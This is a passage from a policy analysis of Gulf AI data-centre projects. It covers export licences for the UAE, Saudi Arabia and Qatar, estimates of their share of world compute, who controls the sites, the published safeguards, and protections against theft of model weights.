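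The site also needs a tenant. American and Emirati officials had said OpenAI would be the first and would eventually take 20% of the 5 GW campus. In September 2026 people familiar with the project told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not signed a lease. Around the same time, Fattah and colleagues reported that the first phase of the campus was no longer called Stargate. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" in the UAE, which could mean it was still negotiating a lease. If Khazna finishes the halls before anyone agrees to rent them, 200 MW of data-centre space could open with few chips running.

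Filling those halls would greatly increase the country's computing capacity. The National, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that all data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 MW. At full load, the first 200 MW would raise that average by more than half.

In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, or late 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The other 4 GW exist only as plans. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that after the attacks officials began redesigning them as a network of sites across the country. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

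Microsoft's expansion may prove the more secure source of demand. The company agreed in late 2025 that Khazna would supply it with 200 MW, and it expected the first part before the end of 2026. It planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE through 2029, including $7.3 billion by the end of 2025. Construction was under way in September 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal.

### Humain's build-out in Saudi Arabia

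The July rule did not ease export controls on Saudi Arabia, which is still in group D:4. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, whether to Humain or to an American company's data centre in Riyadh. Microsoft or xAI can therefore import chips without a licence into Abu Dhabi but not into Saudi Arabia.

Since August 2025, Humain has offered OpenAI's openly published models on chips from the American company Groq, housed in Saudi data centres. Groq and the digital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, had started up a cluster in Dammam before Humain existed. Groq's chips are built to run finished models quickly rather than to train new ones, and counting them is a poor way to compare them with Nvidia's.

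It is less clear how many Nvidia chips Humain has in use. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia expanded their May 2025 partnership with a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that the programme would begin with about 6,000 B300 chips (14 MW), which are of the same generation as the GB300, and that installation was due to start in the last quarter of 2026.

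The other 21,000 chips, drawing 70 MW, are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and are due from mid-2027. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إنفيديا» توسعان تعاونهما في السعودية بقدرة 84 ميغاواط* notes that this part, more than three quarters of the order, still depends on final agreements. A single American customer that Humain did not name would use 50 MW, and Humain's own cloud service would use the other 20.

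The total of 27,000 chips is below Humain's ceiling of 35,000, but the existing licence may not cover them all. Rubin chips are more powerful than GB300s, so each would count as more than one GB300 towards the ceiling. Humain may also have used part of its allowance already.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is supposed to be a much bigger customer. On the day of the November 2025 approvals, it and Humain announced plans for a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. Filling it would take about 250,000 GB300s, seven times what Humain's licence allows. There is little public sign of progress on the project since then, although xAI could be the unnamed American customer in the October order.

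Humain and the developer DataVolt are further along at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, where they broke ground on a campus around September 2026. They are building 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, to be delivered in stages from the last quarter of 2027. DataVolt would own and operate the site.

Humain's targets have grown much faster than its visible capacity. In May 2025 its chief executive hoped for 1.9 GW by 2030. By October 2026 the company wanted 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM. The 84 MW in the latest Nvidia programme is about 5% of the 2027 target. Humain could get closer to that target by counting buildings that have power but no chips, or sites that other companies fill. But its largest known construction site is due to open its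 first 100 MW at the end of 2027, so Humain is unlikely to have 1.7 GW of working AI capacity that year.

Money is another constraint. EnterpriseAM reported that Aramco paid $2.6 billion for 49% of Humain in 2026, leaving the Public Investment Fund with 51%. Reuters estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $30 billion at Stargate UAE, while the Wall Street Journal estimates at least $50 billion in general. At those prices, Aramco's payment would cover between 50 and 90 MW. Humain is also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund and wants to borrow against its contracts with customers.

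The Aramco deal can be read as a sign of commitment, since it gives Humain a large customer with its own energy supply. But Jesse Marks, a consultant interviewed by EnterpriseAM, also suggested that Humain may be struggling to attract private investors and that the sale moves risk from one state-controlled institution to another. The preliminary agreement with Nebius is some evidence of outside demand, but it covers only 50 MW.

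Amazon and Microsoft also have projects in Saudi Arabia. Amazon said in 2026 that it would provide up to 50 MW in its AI Zone with Humain by 2028. Microsoft said its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026, though a cloud region mostly runs ordinary business software and may not be a large AI site. Across the Gulf, work on AI projects worth more than $100 billion has generally continued through the war, with some supply delays, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

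### Qatar joins

On 23 November 2026 the United States made a similar agreement with Qatar, another hereditary monarchy. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, a state AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

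"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", now the US government's official name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human. Commerce's description of QAI as a "national Super Intelligence company" does not mean that QAI has such a system or is close to building one.

The Qatar announcement gives a chip count, unlike the published texts of the UAE agreement. At 2 kW each, 300,000 chips would need about 600 MW. The state company's share is a third of the total, compared with the fifth reportedly planned for G42 in the UAE. That share is nearly three times as many chips as Commerce approved for either G42 or Humain in November 2025. But Commerce did not define "advanced chip". If the limit is a count, Qatar could get much more computing power by waiting for newer models.

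Commerce said the deal includes strict requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS will monitor, but it did not publish the requirements. It said only that it had "agreed to authorize" the exports, so the announcement commits it to future approvals but does not show that any chips have shipped.

### Latest figures for each country

The table gives the latest public figure for each stage as of early December 2026. Where it gives no number, nobody had published one that could be confirmed.

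| Country | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, including a 1 GW first project; a further 200 MW for Microsoft | No licence needed for approved recipients since July 2026; G42's approval ends on 6 April 2027 | First batch under the partnership by May 2026, size unpublished; Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s | None confirmed at the campus; first 200 MW due by the end of 2026 |
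| Saudi Arabia | Humain: 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | No confirmed total for Nvidia chips; installation of about 6,000 due to start in late 2026 | Groq systems; no confirmed figure for Nvidia chips |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028, including 100,000 for QAI | Approvals promised; none disclosed under the deal | None disclosed under the deal | None disclosed under the deal |

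## How much of the world's AI computing power would autocracies hold?

In late 2026, China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the documented share of the Gulf states is well under 1%. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and a handful of American companies own most of it. If the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar built everything they have announced for 2030 while the rest of the world built nothing, they would hold about a fifth. The concern about Gulf autocracies is therefore about what they plan to build and what that might lead to, rather than what they have now.

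### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia sells the GB300 in a rack of 72 chips that draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 1.94 kilowatts per chip. This figure can be partly checked against the manufacturer's rating for the chip alone. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists 1,400 watts for a chip with the GB300's 288 gigabytes of memory, so 72 chips would use 101 kilowatts. That leaves 39 kilowatts for the rack's 36 central processors, its network switches and fans, and the losses from converting electricity, which is plausible.

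Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that cooling and other building loads add 20–50% to the power demand of a data centre's racks.

| Number of GB300s | Where the number comes from | Power for the racks | Power including cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | Ceiling for G42, and separately for Humain, in November 2025 | 68 MW | 80–100 MW |
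| 300,000 | Qatar's allowance through 2028 | 580 MW | 700–870 MW |
| 500,000 | Reported yearly quota for the UAE | 970 MW | 1,170–1,460 MW |

In May 2025, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, estimated that the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s, according to Combs's *UAE chip deal*. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, almost the same as the 1.94 kilowatts for the GB300. But the B200 is an older chip that draws only about 1 kilowatt itself, so Heim's estimate, unlike the GB300 figure, leaves power for cooling.

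The governments did not specify in their announcements whether the campus's 5 GW is all for racks or must also cover cooling. The campus could run about 2.6 million GB300s if all the power goes to racks, but only 1.7 to 2.1 million if some is needed for cooling.

### How much AI compute exists, and where

Megawatts are only a rough guide to computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The unit is based on specifications, so it doesn't capture differences in memory and networking that affect real performance. The sales estimates are also uncertain, with the high end of the range typically about twice the low end.

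By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take about three months to install, perhaps 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the 16 million gives roughly 40 million H100e running in late 2026. If installation takes six months, the total is closer to 30 million. The percentages below use 40 million, and would be about a third higher with the smaller total.

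Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, is the newest estimate by country and uses customs records. It reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch's summary does not give a separate figure for the Gulf.

In an older dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% and China 15%. China's share is a third lower in the newer figures, but this doesn't show a decline, because the older figures cover only the large systems that researchers could identify, while the newer ones try to account for all chips. China's numbers are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on clusters, warned that the Chinese figures should be read as lower bounds because little information about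 the country's computing infrastructure is public.

A count of all autocracies would also include part of the remaining 18%. V-Dem classifies India and Singapore as electoral autocracies, for example, and both have large data-centre industries. By location, autocracies therefore have at least 10% of world compute, which is China's share, and at most 28%. The true figure is probably much closer to 10%, since the remaining 18% also includes Japan and nearly all of Europe.

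### The Gulf's share at each stage

The Gulf's share depends on whether one counts chips that are running, chips that Washington has approved, or chips that someone hopes to install.

| Stage | What it includes | Compute | Share of world compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented in place | Microsoft's first licensed chips in the UAE | 7,000 H100e | 0.02% |
| Licensed, with a published quantity | Ceilings for G42 and Humain, plus all of Microsoft's licensed chips in the UAE | 200,000 H100e | 0.5% |
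| Due by the end of 2026 | First 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus | 250,000 H100e | 0.6% |
| Promised through 2028 | Qatar's 300,000 chips, if all are GB300s | 750,000 H100e | 1.9% |
| Planned for about 2028 | Full first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi | 2 million H100e | 5% |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. G42 might put its licensed chips in the first 200 MW, for instance.

The 7,000 H100e figure is a minimum, because the UAE has since received at least one more batch of chips, of unknown size, and Humain uses chips from Groq, a company Epoch does not track. Even if every chip in the second row were running, the three countries would have about half of one percent of the world's compute. The UAE is no longer limited to the amount in that row, because approved buyers there have not needed licences since July 2026.

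The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be small by American standards. The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. It has 1,246 MW of power for computing equipment and computing power equivalent to nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, about six times what the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would provide. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW, and Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW.

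The full gigawatt would have more compute than any site running today. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that it will be ready in January 2028, with 2 million H100e. That date is uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image is from November 2025 and G42 was aiming for late 2028. Epoch AI also expects two American sites, Meta's Hyperion and a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have about 3.5 million H100e or more by January 2028.

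A project of fixed size also becomes a smaller share of world compute as the total grows. If world compute grows 2.6-fold again by the end of 2027, about 110 million H100e will be running. The Abu Dhabi gigawatt would then be less than 2% of the total, compared with 5% of today's.

Plans for 2030 are easier to compare in gigawatts, because nobody knows which chips the data centers will use. The UAE plans the 5 GW campus and Microsoft's 0.2 GW, Humain wants 3 GW, and Qatar's chips would need about 0.6 GW. The total is about 8.8 GW.

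The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. The 86 sites it tracked in September held about 44% of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. If the 99 sites held the same share, AI computing equipment worldwide would have roughly 35 GW of power. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because 99 sites should hold more than 44%.

The Gulf's plans for 2030 are therefore about a quarter as large as everything running now. What share they would give the Gulf depends on how much everyone else builds:

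| World capacity in 2030 | Gulf share if it builds all 8.8 GW |
|---|---|
| 44 GW (only the Gulf adds any) | 20% |
| 105 GW (three times today's) | 8% |
| 350 GW (ten times today's) | 2.5% |

The top row is an extreme case, since the United States already has several new sites under construction. But Epoch notes that investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising quickly after 2026. The Gulf would gain share if American companies ran short of money or electricity while Gulf governments kept spending. However, if American companies ran short of money, that could also stop the Gulf projects, most of which need American tenants.

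### Counting by host, owner or user

All of these shares count a chip toward the country where it is located. It would be just as reasonable to count it toward the country of the company that owns it, or toward that of the company that uses it to train or run models.

The methods can give different answers because leading AI developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI keeps separate databases for this reason, and its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) cautions that it covers ownership, not use. At the Lake Mariner data centre in New York State, for example, the cloud company Fluidstack owns the chips, and Epoch lists Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as the users. Counting by location would assign the whole site to the United States, while counting by use would assign part of it to the United Arab Emirates.

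The United States has by far the most AI compute in the world, by both location and ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share is close to the 72% located in the United States partly by coincidence, since these companies also have chips abroad and other American firms own chips at home.

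Use is less concentrated in any one company. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the compute running at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, all American, together used less than half.

The UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies, gives a clearer example of what the choice of method does. Suppose all of one year's chips are GB300s and all are running in the UAE:

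| Counting method | Chips that count as Emirati | Power for the racks | Share of world compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By host country | 500,000 | 970 MW | 3.1% |
| By owner | 100,000 | 190 MW | 0.6% |
| By user, if G42 uses all its own chips | 100,000 | 190 MW | 0.6% |
| By user, if OpenAI rents all of G42's chips | 0 | 0 MW | 0% |
| By user, if G42 uses its own chips and other Emirati companies rent a quarter of the American ones | 200,000 | 390 MW | 1.3% |

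Epoch's assumptions for Stargate UAE are close to the case in which OpenAI rents all of G42's chips. Epoch lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, although OpenAI had not signed a lease as of September 2026. Under this method, the user is the company running the model, so OpenAI still counts as the user when an Emirati ministry sends questions to ChatGPT.

People on each side of the debate tend to choose the method that suits them. Critics who warn about 5 GW in an autocracy count by host country. Patel and colleagues based part of their defense of the deal on a count by operator, and called non-American operations "a tiny portion of the pie". But a fifth is hard to call tiny. G42 would have received 100,000 chips a year, nearly three times as many as Washington approved for it in November 2025.

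The split was also open to change. In July 2025 American officials discussed cutting off G42's direct access to its fifth of the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. If American companies had taken over G42's part, the Emirati share by ownership would have fallen to zero, even though the chips would have stayed in Abu Dhabi. Instead, Washington eventually let G42 temporarily buy chips without a licence.

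Counting Humain's Nvidia chips by location or by ownership should give Saudi Arabia nearly the same total, because Humain is expected to own most of them. Counting by use may give a lower total, because an unnamed American customer is due to take 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's October 2026 order. About 60% of that order would then count as American.

The three methods suit different purposes because hosts, owners and users have different kinds of control. A host government can cut the power or send in soldiers, an owner can decide whom to rent to, and a user decides what the chips compute. In judging whether the deals concentrate compute in autocracies, the host figure gives the upper limit, and the owner figure is the better measure of what Gulf rulers hold directly. Counted by owner, the reported quota would add less than 1% of today's world compute each year.

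### China has far more than the Gulf

V-Dem also classifies China as a closed autocracy, and China has much more compute than the Gulf. It had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. That figure follows from a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, whose median estimate was that 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of the country's total, had reached China illegally. It also fits the customs-based estimate, since 2 million is a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide.

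At the end of 2025, China had ten times as much computing power as the United States has licensed for the Gulf, counting only licenses with published quantities. But the gigawatt of capacity planned in Abu Dhabi would provide about as much computing power as all of China had then.

Chinese data centres look larger in megawatts than in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of capacity and the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI's Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing power from each megawatt because its chips are more efficient. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's most serious shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. According to Epoch, Nvidia has 73 times as much available in 2026, though the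 gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028.

American chips could therefore raise China's share considerably. The Commerce Department approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. The companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

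The approvals included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both older than the GB300. An H200 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approved chips come to roughly 880,000 H100e or more. That is about five times the compute in the GB300 approvals for G42 and Humain combined, and more than 40% of China's total at the end of 2025. The chips would count as Chinese by every method, since Chinese companies would house, own and use them.

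Eastland and Ford name some of the buyers in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon had already put Tencent on its list of companies linked to China's military, and it added the other three in June 2026, after the approvals.

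There is no evidence that most of these chips reached China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales there in the three months to October 2026. In the previous quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or at most about $1.1 billion. If an H200 costs between $25,000 and $30,000, Nvidia sold no more than about 140,000 of them there over the two quarters, a sixth of the number approved. This estimate excludes AMD, which has not published a comparable figure. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with approved licences.

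The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies requested more than 3 million, but Washington approved about a quarter of their requests.

Counting compute by who uses it would raise China's share above a tenth, because Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Neither the customs data nor the smuggling estimate counts those chips as China's. Epoch's list of large sites includes one in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, that was due to reach 490,000 H100e in October 2026. That could be more compute than all the Gulf chips licensed so far in published quantities. The list does not name the site's owner, and public data do not show who uses it.

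## Who controls a data centre that one state hosts and another supplies?

Gulf governments could take over these data centres within hours because they control the land and electricity the centres need. The United States controls the supply of new chips, and by cutting it off could leave a data centre far behind its rivals within a few years. Whoever operates the machines decides what they do from day to day. American companies are due to run Stargate UAE, while state-owned Humain runs its own Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia.

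### Five kinds of control

The table shows separately who controls the land and power, the buildings and chips, daily operation, the choice of customers, and future supplies and software. The Stargate column describes the plan, because OpenAI had not signed a lease as of September 2026.

| Control over | Stargate UAE | A cluster that G42 owns and runs | A Humain cluster of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
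| Land and power | Emirati state | Emirati state | Saudi state |
| Buildings and chips | G42, probably including the chips | G42 | Humain; sometimes a local developer owns the building |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle run the computing, G42 the facility | G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Humain |
| Choice of customers | OpenAI and Oracle, within US rules | G42, within US rules | Humain, within US rules |
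| Future supplies and software | BIS, Nvidia, Cisco, OpenAI and Oracle | BIS, Nvidia and other American suppliers | BIS, Nvidia and other American suppliers |

Control over electricity gives the Emirati state more leverage over a tenant than an ordinary landlord has. State-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, according to The National, and two of them are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres. The UAE does not yet let companies sign their own purchase agreements with power producers. If the government cut off an American tenant's electricity during a dispute, the tenant might have little to rely on except its backup generators.

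Chavez expected American companies to run the AI systems at Stargate UAE and the UAE to run the facility. G42's staff would control physical access and cooling, while the Americans would control the software. Microsoft already has a similar arrangement in G42's data centres, where it operates Azure in a separate enclave.

The Saudi government has more direct control over Humain's Nvidia clusters. Saudi officials described the planned 18,000-chip supercomputer as a sovereign asset for training national models. Humain received at least some Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some government services reportedly use them, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. For those services, Saudi state bodies are the landlord, owner, operator and customer.

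### How the safeguards work

When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced its deal with Qatar in November 2026, it said that its earlier deals in the region also included requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks. Commerce has not published the detailed terms of any of these deals, including what G42 and Humain must report to BIS or how often.

G42 promised to check customers' names against the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties. Patel and colleagues suggest strict checks on anyone renting more than a set amount of compute, but warn that front companies can defeat such checks.

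Limits on physical access keep unauthorised people away from the machines, but remote access needs separate limits because a customer in another country can use a chip without moving it.

The UAE's scheme for securing the chips is the Regulated Technology Environment. G42, an Emirati AI company, says it developed the scheme with guidance from the UAE and US governments, along the lines of a standard American catalogue of security controls. G42 screens staff, logs activity and separates the controlled chips from its other systems. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the United States, did not say who would carry out the promised audits.

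By spring 2026 the State Department was calling the scheme "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government. G42 had so far only announced plans for an important addition, a "common operating picture", which would continuously record where its American chips are, who controls them and what they may be used for. It also intends to track the chips' use cryptographically.

Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that G42 had agreed to build the system so that American officials could check for prohibited access, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. But in its account of a meeting in late March, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it. American officials therefore probably couldn't monitor G42's chips continuously then.

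| Arrangement | What is public | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Some terms, but not the text | A joint committee of the two companies, meant to meet quarterly | Financial penalties; arbitration in London |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Descriptions by G42 and officials | Both governments and unnamed outside auditors | Unpublished |
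| Humain's approval, November 2025 | The ceiling on chips | BIS | BIS can revoke the licence |
| UAE approved list, July 2026 | The full rule | BIS | BIS can remove a company |

The Microsoft agreement has the clearest means of enforcement, but it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE or Humain, and no American agency responsible for monitoring how foreign sites use American AI technology. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the officer mainly works to stop goods from reaching the wrong buyer, and confirming that every chip is in place does not show which models the operator is training.

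### What licence-free status changed

Since July 2026, BIS has been unable to delay G42's chip imports or attach conditions to them through individual licences. G42 describes its security scheme as a way to meet licence obligations, but chips that need no licence carry no such obligations. BIS's main remaining sanction is to end G42's approval altogether, which is harder to use over a minor breach than delaying a shipment.

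The approval's expiry on 6 April 2027 restores some of that leverage. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* reads the rule as requiring an American headquarters, which would be a much smaller change than a sale. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), the political economist June Park says she thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its status than to restructure the company.

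BIS could remove American companies from the list too, so TNW overstates its case when it argues that American ownership would turn a licence into a property right that never needs renewing. American majority shareholders could appoint G42's managers and decide whom it serves, but the Emirati state would still control the land and electricity.

If G42's approval lapsed, Emirati government agencies could still import chips for themselves. Humain's position is weaker than G42's. Park points out that Washington can revoke a Saudi licence for a particular product or user.

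The November 2026 rule on remote access gives BIS some authority over chips that have already arrived. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator may need a licence before using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company. The rule does not restrict what a Gulf government does with its own chips.

### If the host government wants customers' data

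American operators are still subject to local law. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. A government could deliver such an order in a day. The operator could comply, challenge the order in a local court or refuse, but its local employees might face the consequences of a refusal.

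Encryption protects stored files if only the customer has the key. Data that a model is processing is harder to protect, because the chip normally has to decrypt it first. The consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

The Emirati government might not need a formal order to access a cluster that G42 runs, since its national security adviser chairs the company. American auditors could detect an intrusion from the access logs, if they can see them. But the published safeguards are mainly meant to keep American technology from outsiders, and nothing in them clearly protects a customer from the Emirati state.

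The government would mainly risk losing business, because foreign banks and ministries would hesitate to use Gulf data centres if they learned of such an order. Both Gulf states have proposed "digital embassies" for foreign governments, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*. A digital embassy keeps a state's data on servers in another country but under the state's own law. Estonia has kept copies of government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the embassy without Estonian approval. This protection depends on the host keeping its word, because the host still controls the surrounding territory.

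American law can also require American operators to hand over data they hold abroad, so a customer in Abu Dhabi could be exposed to two governments.

### If an American operator refuses a government customer

OpenAI or Microsoft could close a ministry's account in minutes if the ministry used a model in a forbidden way, but the commercial cost might be large. OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Chavez warned a year earlier that American companies might compromise on human rights to keep Gulf money and markets.

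G42 could also retaliate as landlord, for instance by refusing to renew a lease. The operator would then have to move its other customers to data centres elsewhere.

If the company refused, the ministry would lose access to its models but could still use others. Humain already offers openly published models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without the developer's permission. Emirati agencies can import their own chips to do the same, although ordering and installing a large cluster would take months. An American operator's refusal therefore has the most effect when the government urgently needs a capability that open models lack.

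### If Washington stops supplies

BIS could probably reverse its July 2026 rule within days, as quickly as it introduced it. Nvidia would then have to stop shipping to the affected buyers.

If the United States stopped exporting chips to the Gulf, those already there would keep running. But if world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a cluster that could not add chips would have only 15% of its original share of that capacity after two years. American companies could do more immediate damage by withdrawing cloud services, software updates and technical support.

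The Gulf states would have few good alternatives at first. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, and Huawei's output is far too small to replace Nvidia's.

Restricting chip supplies would hurt the United States more over time. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's article in Townhall, cites a precedent from 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts. Gulf buyers would have a similar reason to support a Chinese or domestic supplier. American companies would also lose sales, and a broad ban would hurt American tenants in the same data centres.

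For these reasons, a complete cut-off is credible mainly as a response to something serious. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf are now locked in to each other, and he finds a full reversal hard to imagine. Chavez prefers oversight that catches problems early, because revoking a licence is expensive and comes after the damage. War on the Rocks similarly calls American leverage in the Gulf fragile without compliance rules that Washington can enforce.

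### If the host seizes the site

Soldiers could occupy a data centre in hours. G42 owns the buildings at Stargate UAE, so the government would not have to take them from an American owner. A seizure would mean expelling OpenAI's and Oracle's staff and taking over the machines. Microsoft has more money at risk because of its planned spending in the UAE.

The American operators could cancel passwords and delete encryption keys before losing contact, but they probably could not disable the hardware. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no remote "kill switch". Core42 and Humain already run large clusters, so Gulf engineers could probably get a seized cluster working again, perhaps within weeks.

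The government would then face a cut-off in supplies, and Washington could retaliate against Emirati property. In the July rule published in the Federal Register, BIS valued the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Core42 is expanding its site in New York State, where Washington is the host, from 18 to 60 MW. The UAE also relies on American military protection. Reuters confirmed that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops.

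Oil concessions are a partial precedent. They gave foreign companies exclusive rights to produce oil on large areas of land in the Middle East, and governments later nationalised the industry. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares these concessions with today's contracts for national AI systems, but notes that oil companies came for a resource in the host's ground, whereas AI companies bring the resource with them. Governments that nationalised oil fields kept the oil, but a government that nationalised a data centre would need foreign suppliers to replace its chips, which age quickly.

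A host state is more likely to apply gradual pressure than to seize a data centre by military force, at least in peacetime. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state may change its rules on tax, energy or data once they have spent their money and cannot move the asset. A government could raise electricity prices or demand a share of the computing capacity without provoking the reaction that a seizure would.

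Brookings also warns that American companies could come to depend on foreign sites, which would let a host threaten to interrupt service during a diplomatic dispute. Large cloud companies can limit this danger by keeping spare capacity elsewhere, but an interruption could still do harm. After Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE, the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there.

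### Chips without weights

A seized cluster is much more useful if it contains the weights of a leading model. The new operator could then run that model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, instead of having to use an openly published model or train its own. This advantage matters less when open models are nearly as good as closed ones.

Weights are also easier to move than chips, and although Washington can stop future chip deliveries, it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. Patel and colleagues note that the weights of an advanced model fit into a few terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy 3 terabytes in 40 minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch that to about four weeks, giving the operator's security staff time to notice.

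Patel and colleagues recommend four layers of protection:

- Security teams should defend the network to the standard of the best American operators and hire outside experts to attack it.
- Weights should stay in protected hardware that customers' software cannot reach, with limits on outgoing traffic.
- Inspectors should arrive unannounced, and cameras should cover the site.
- Operators should screen employees and train them to recognise bribery and infiltration.

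The proposed last layer is cooperation with both American and Emirati intelligence agencies. That may help against Chinese spies, but it offers little protection if the Emirati government itself wants the model weights.

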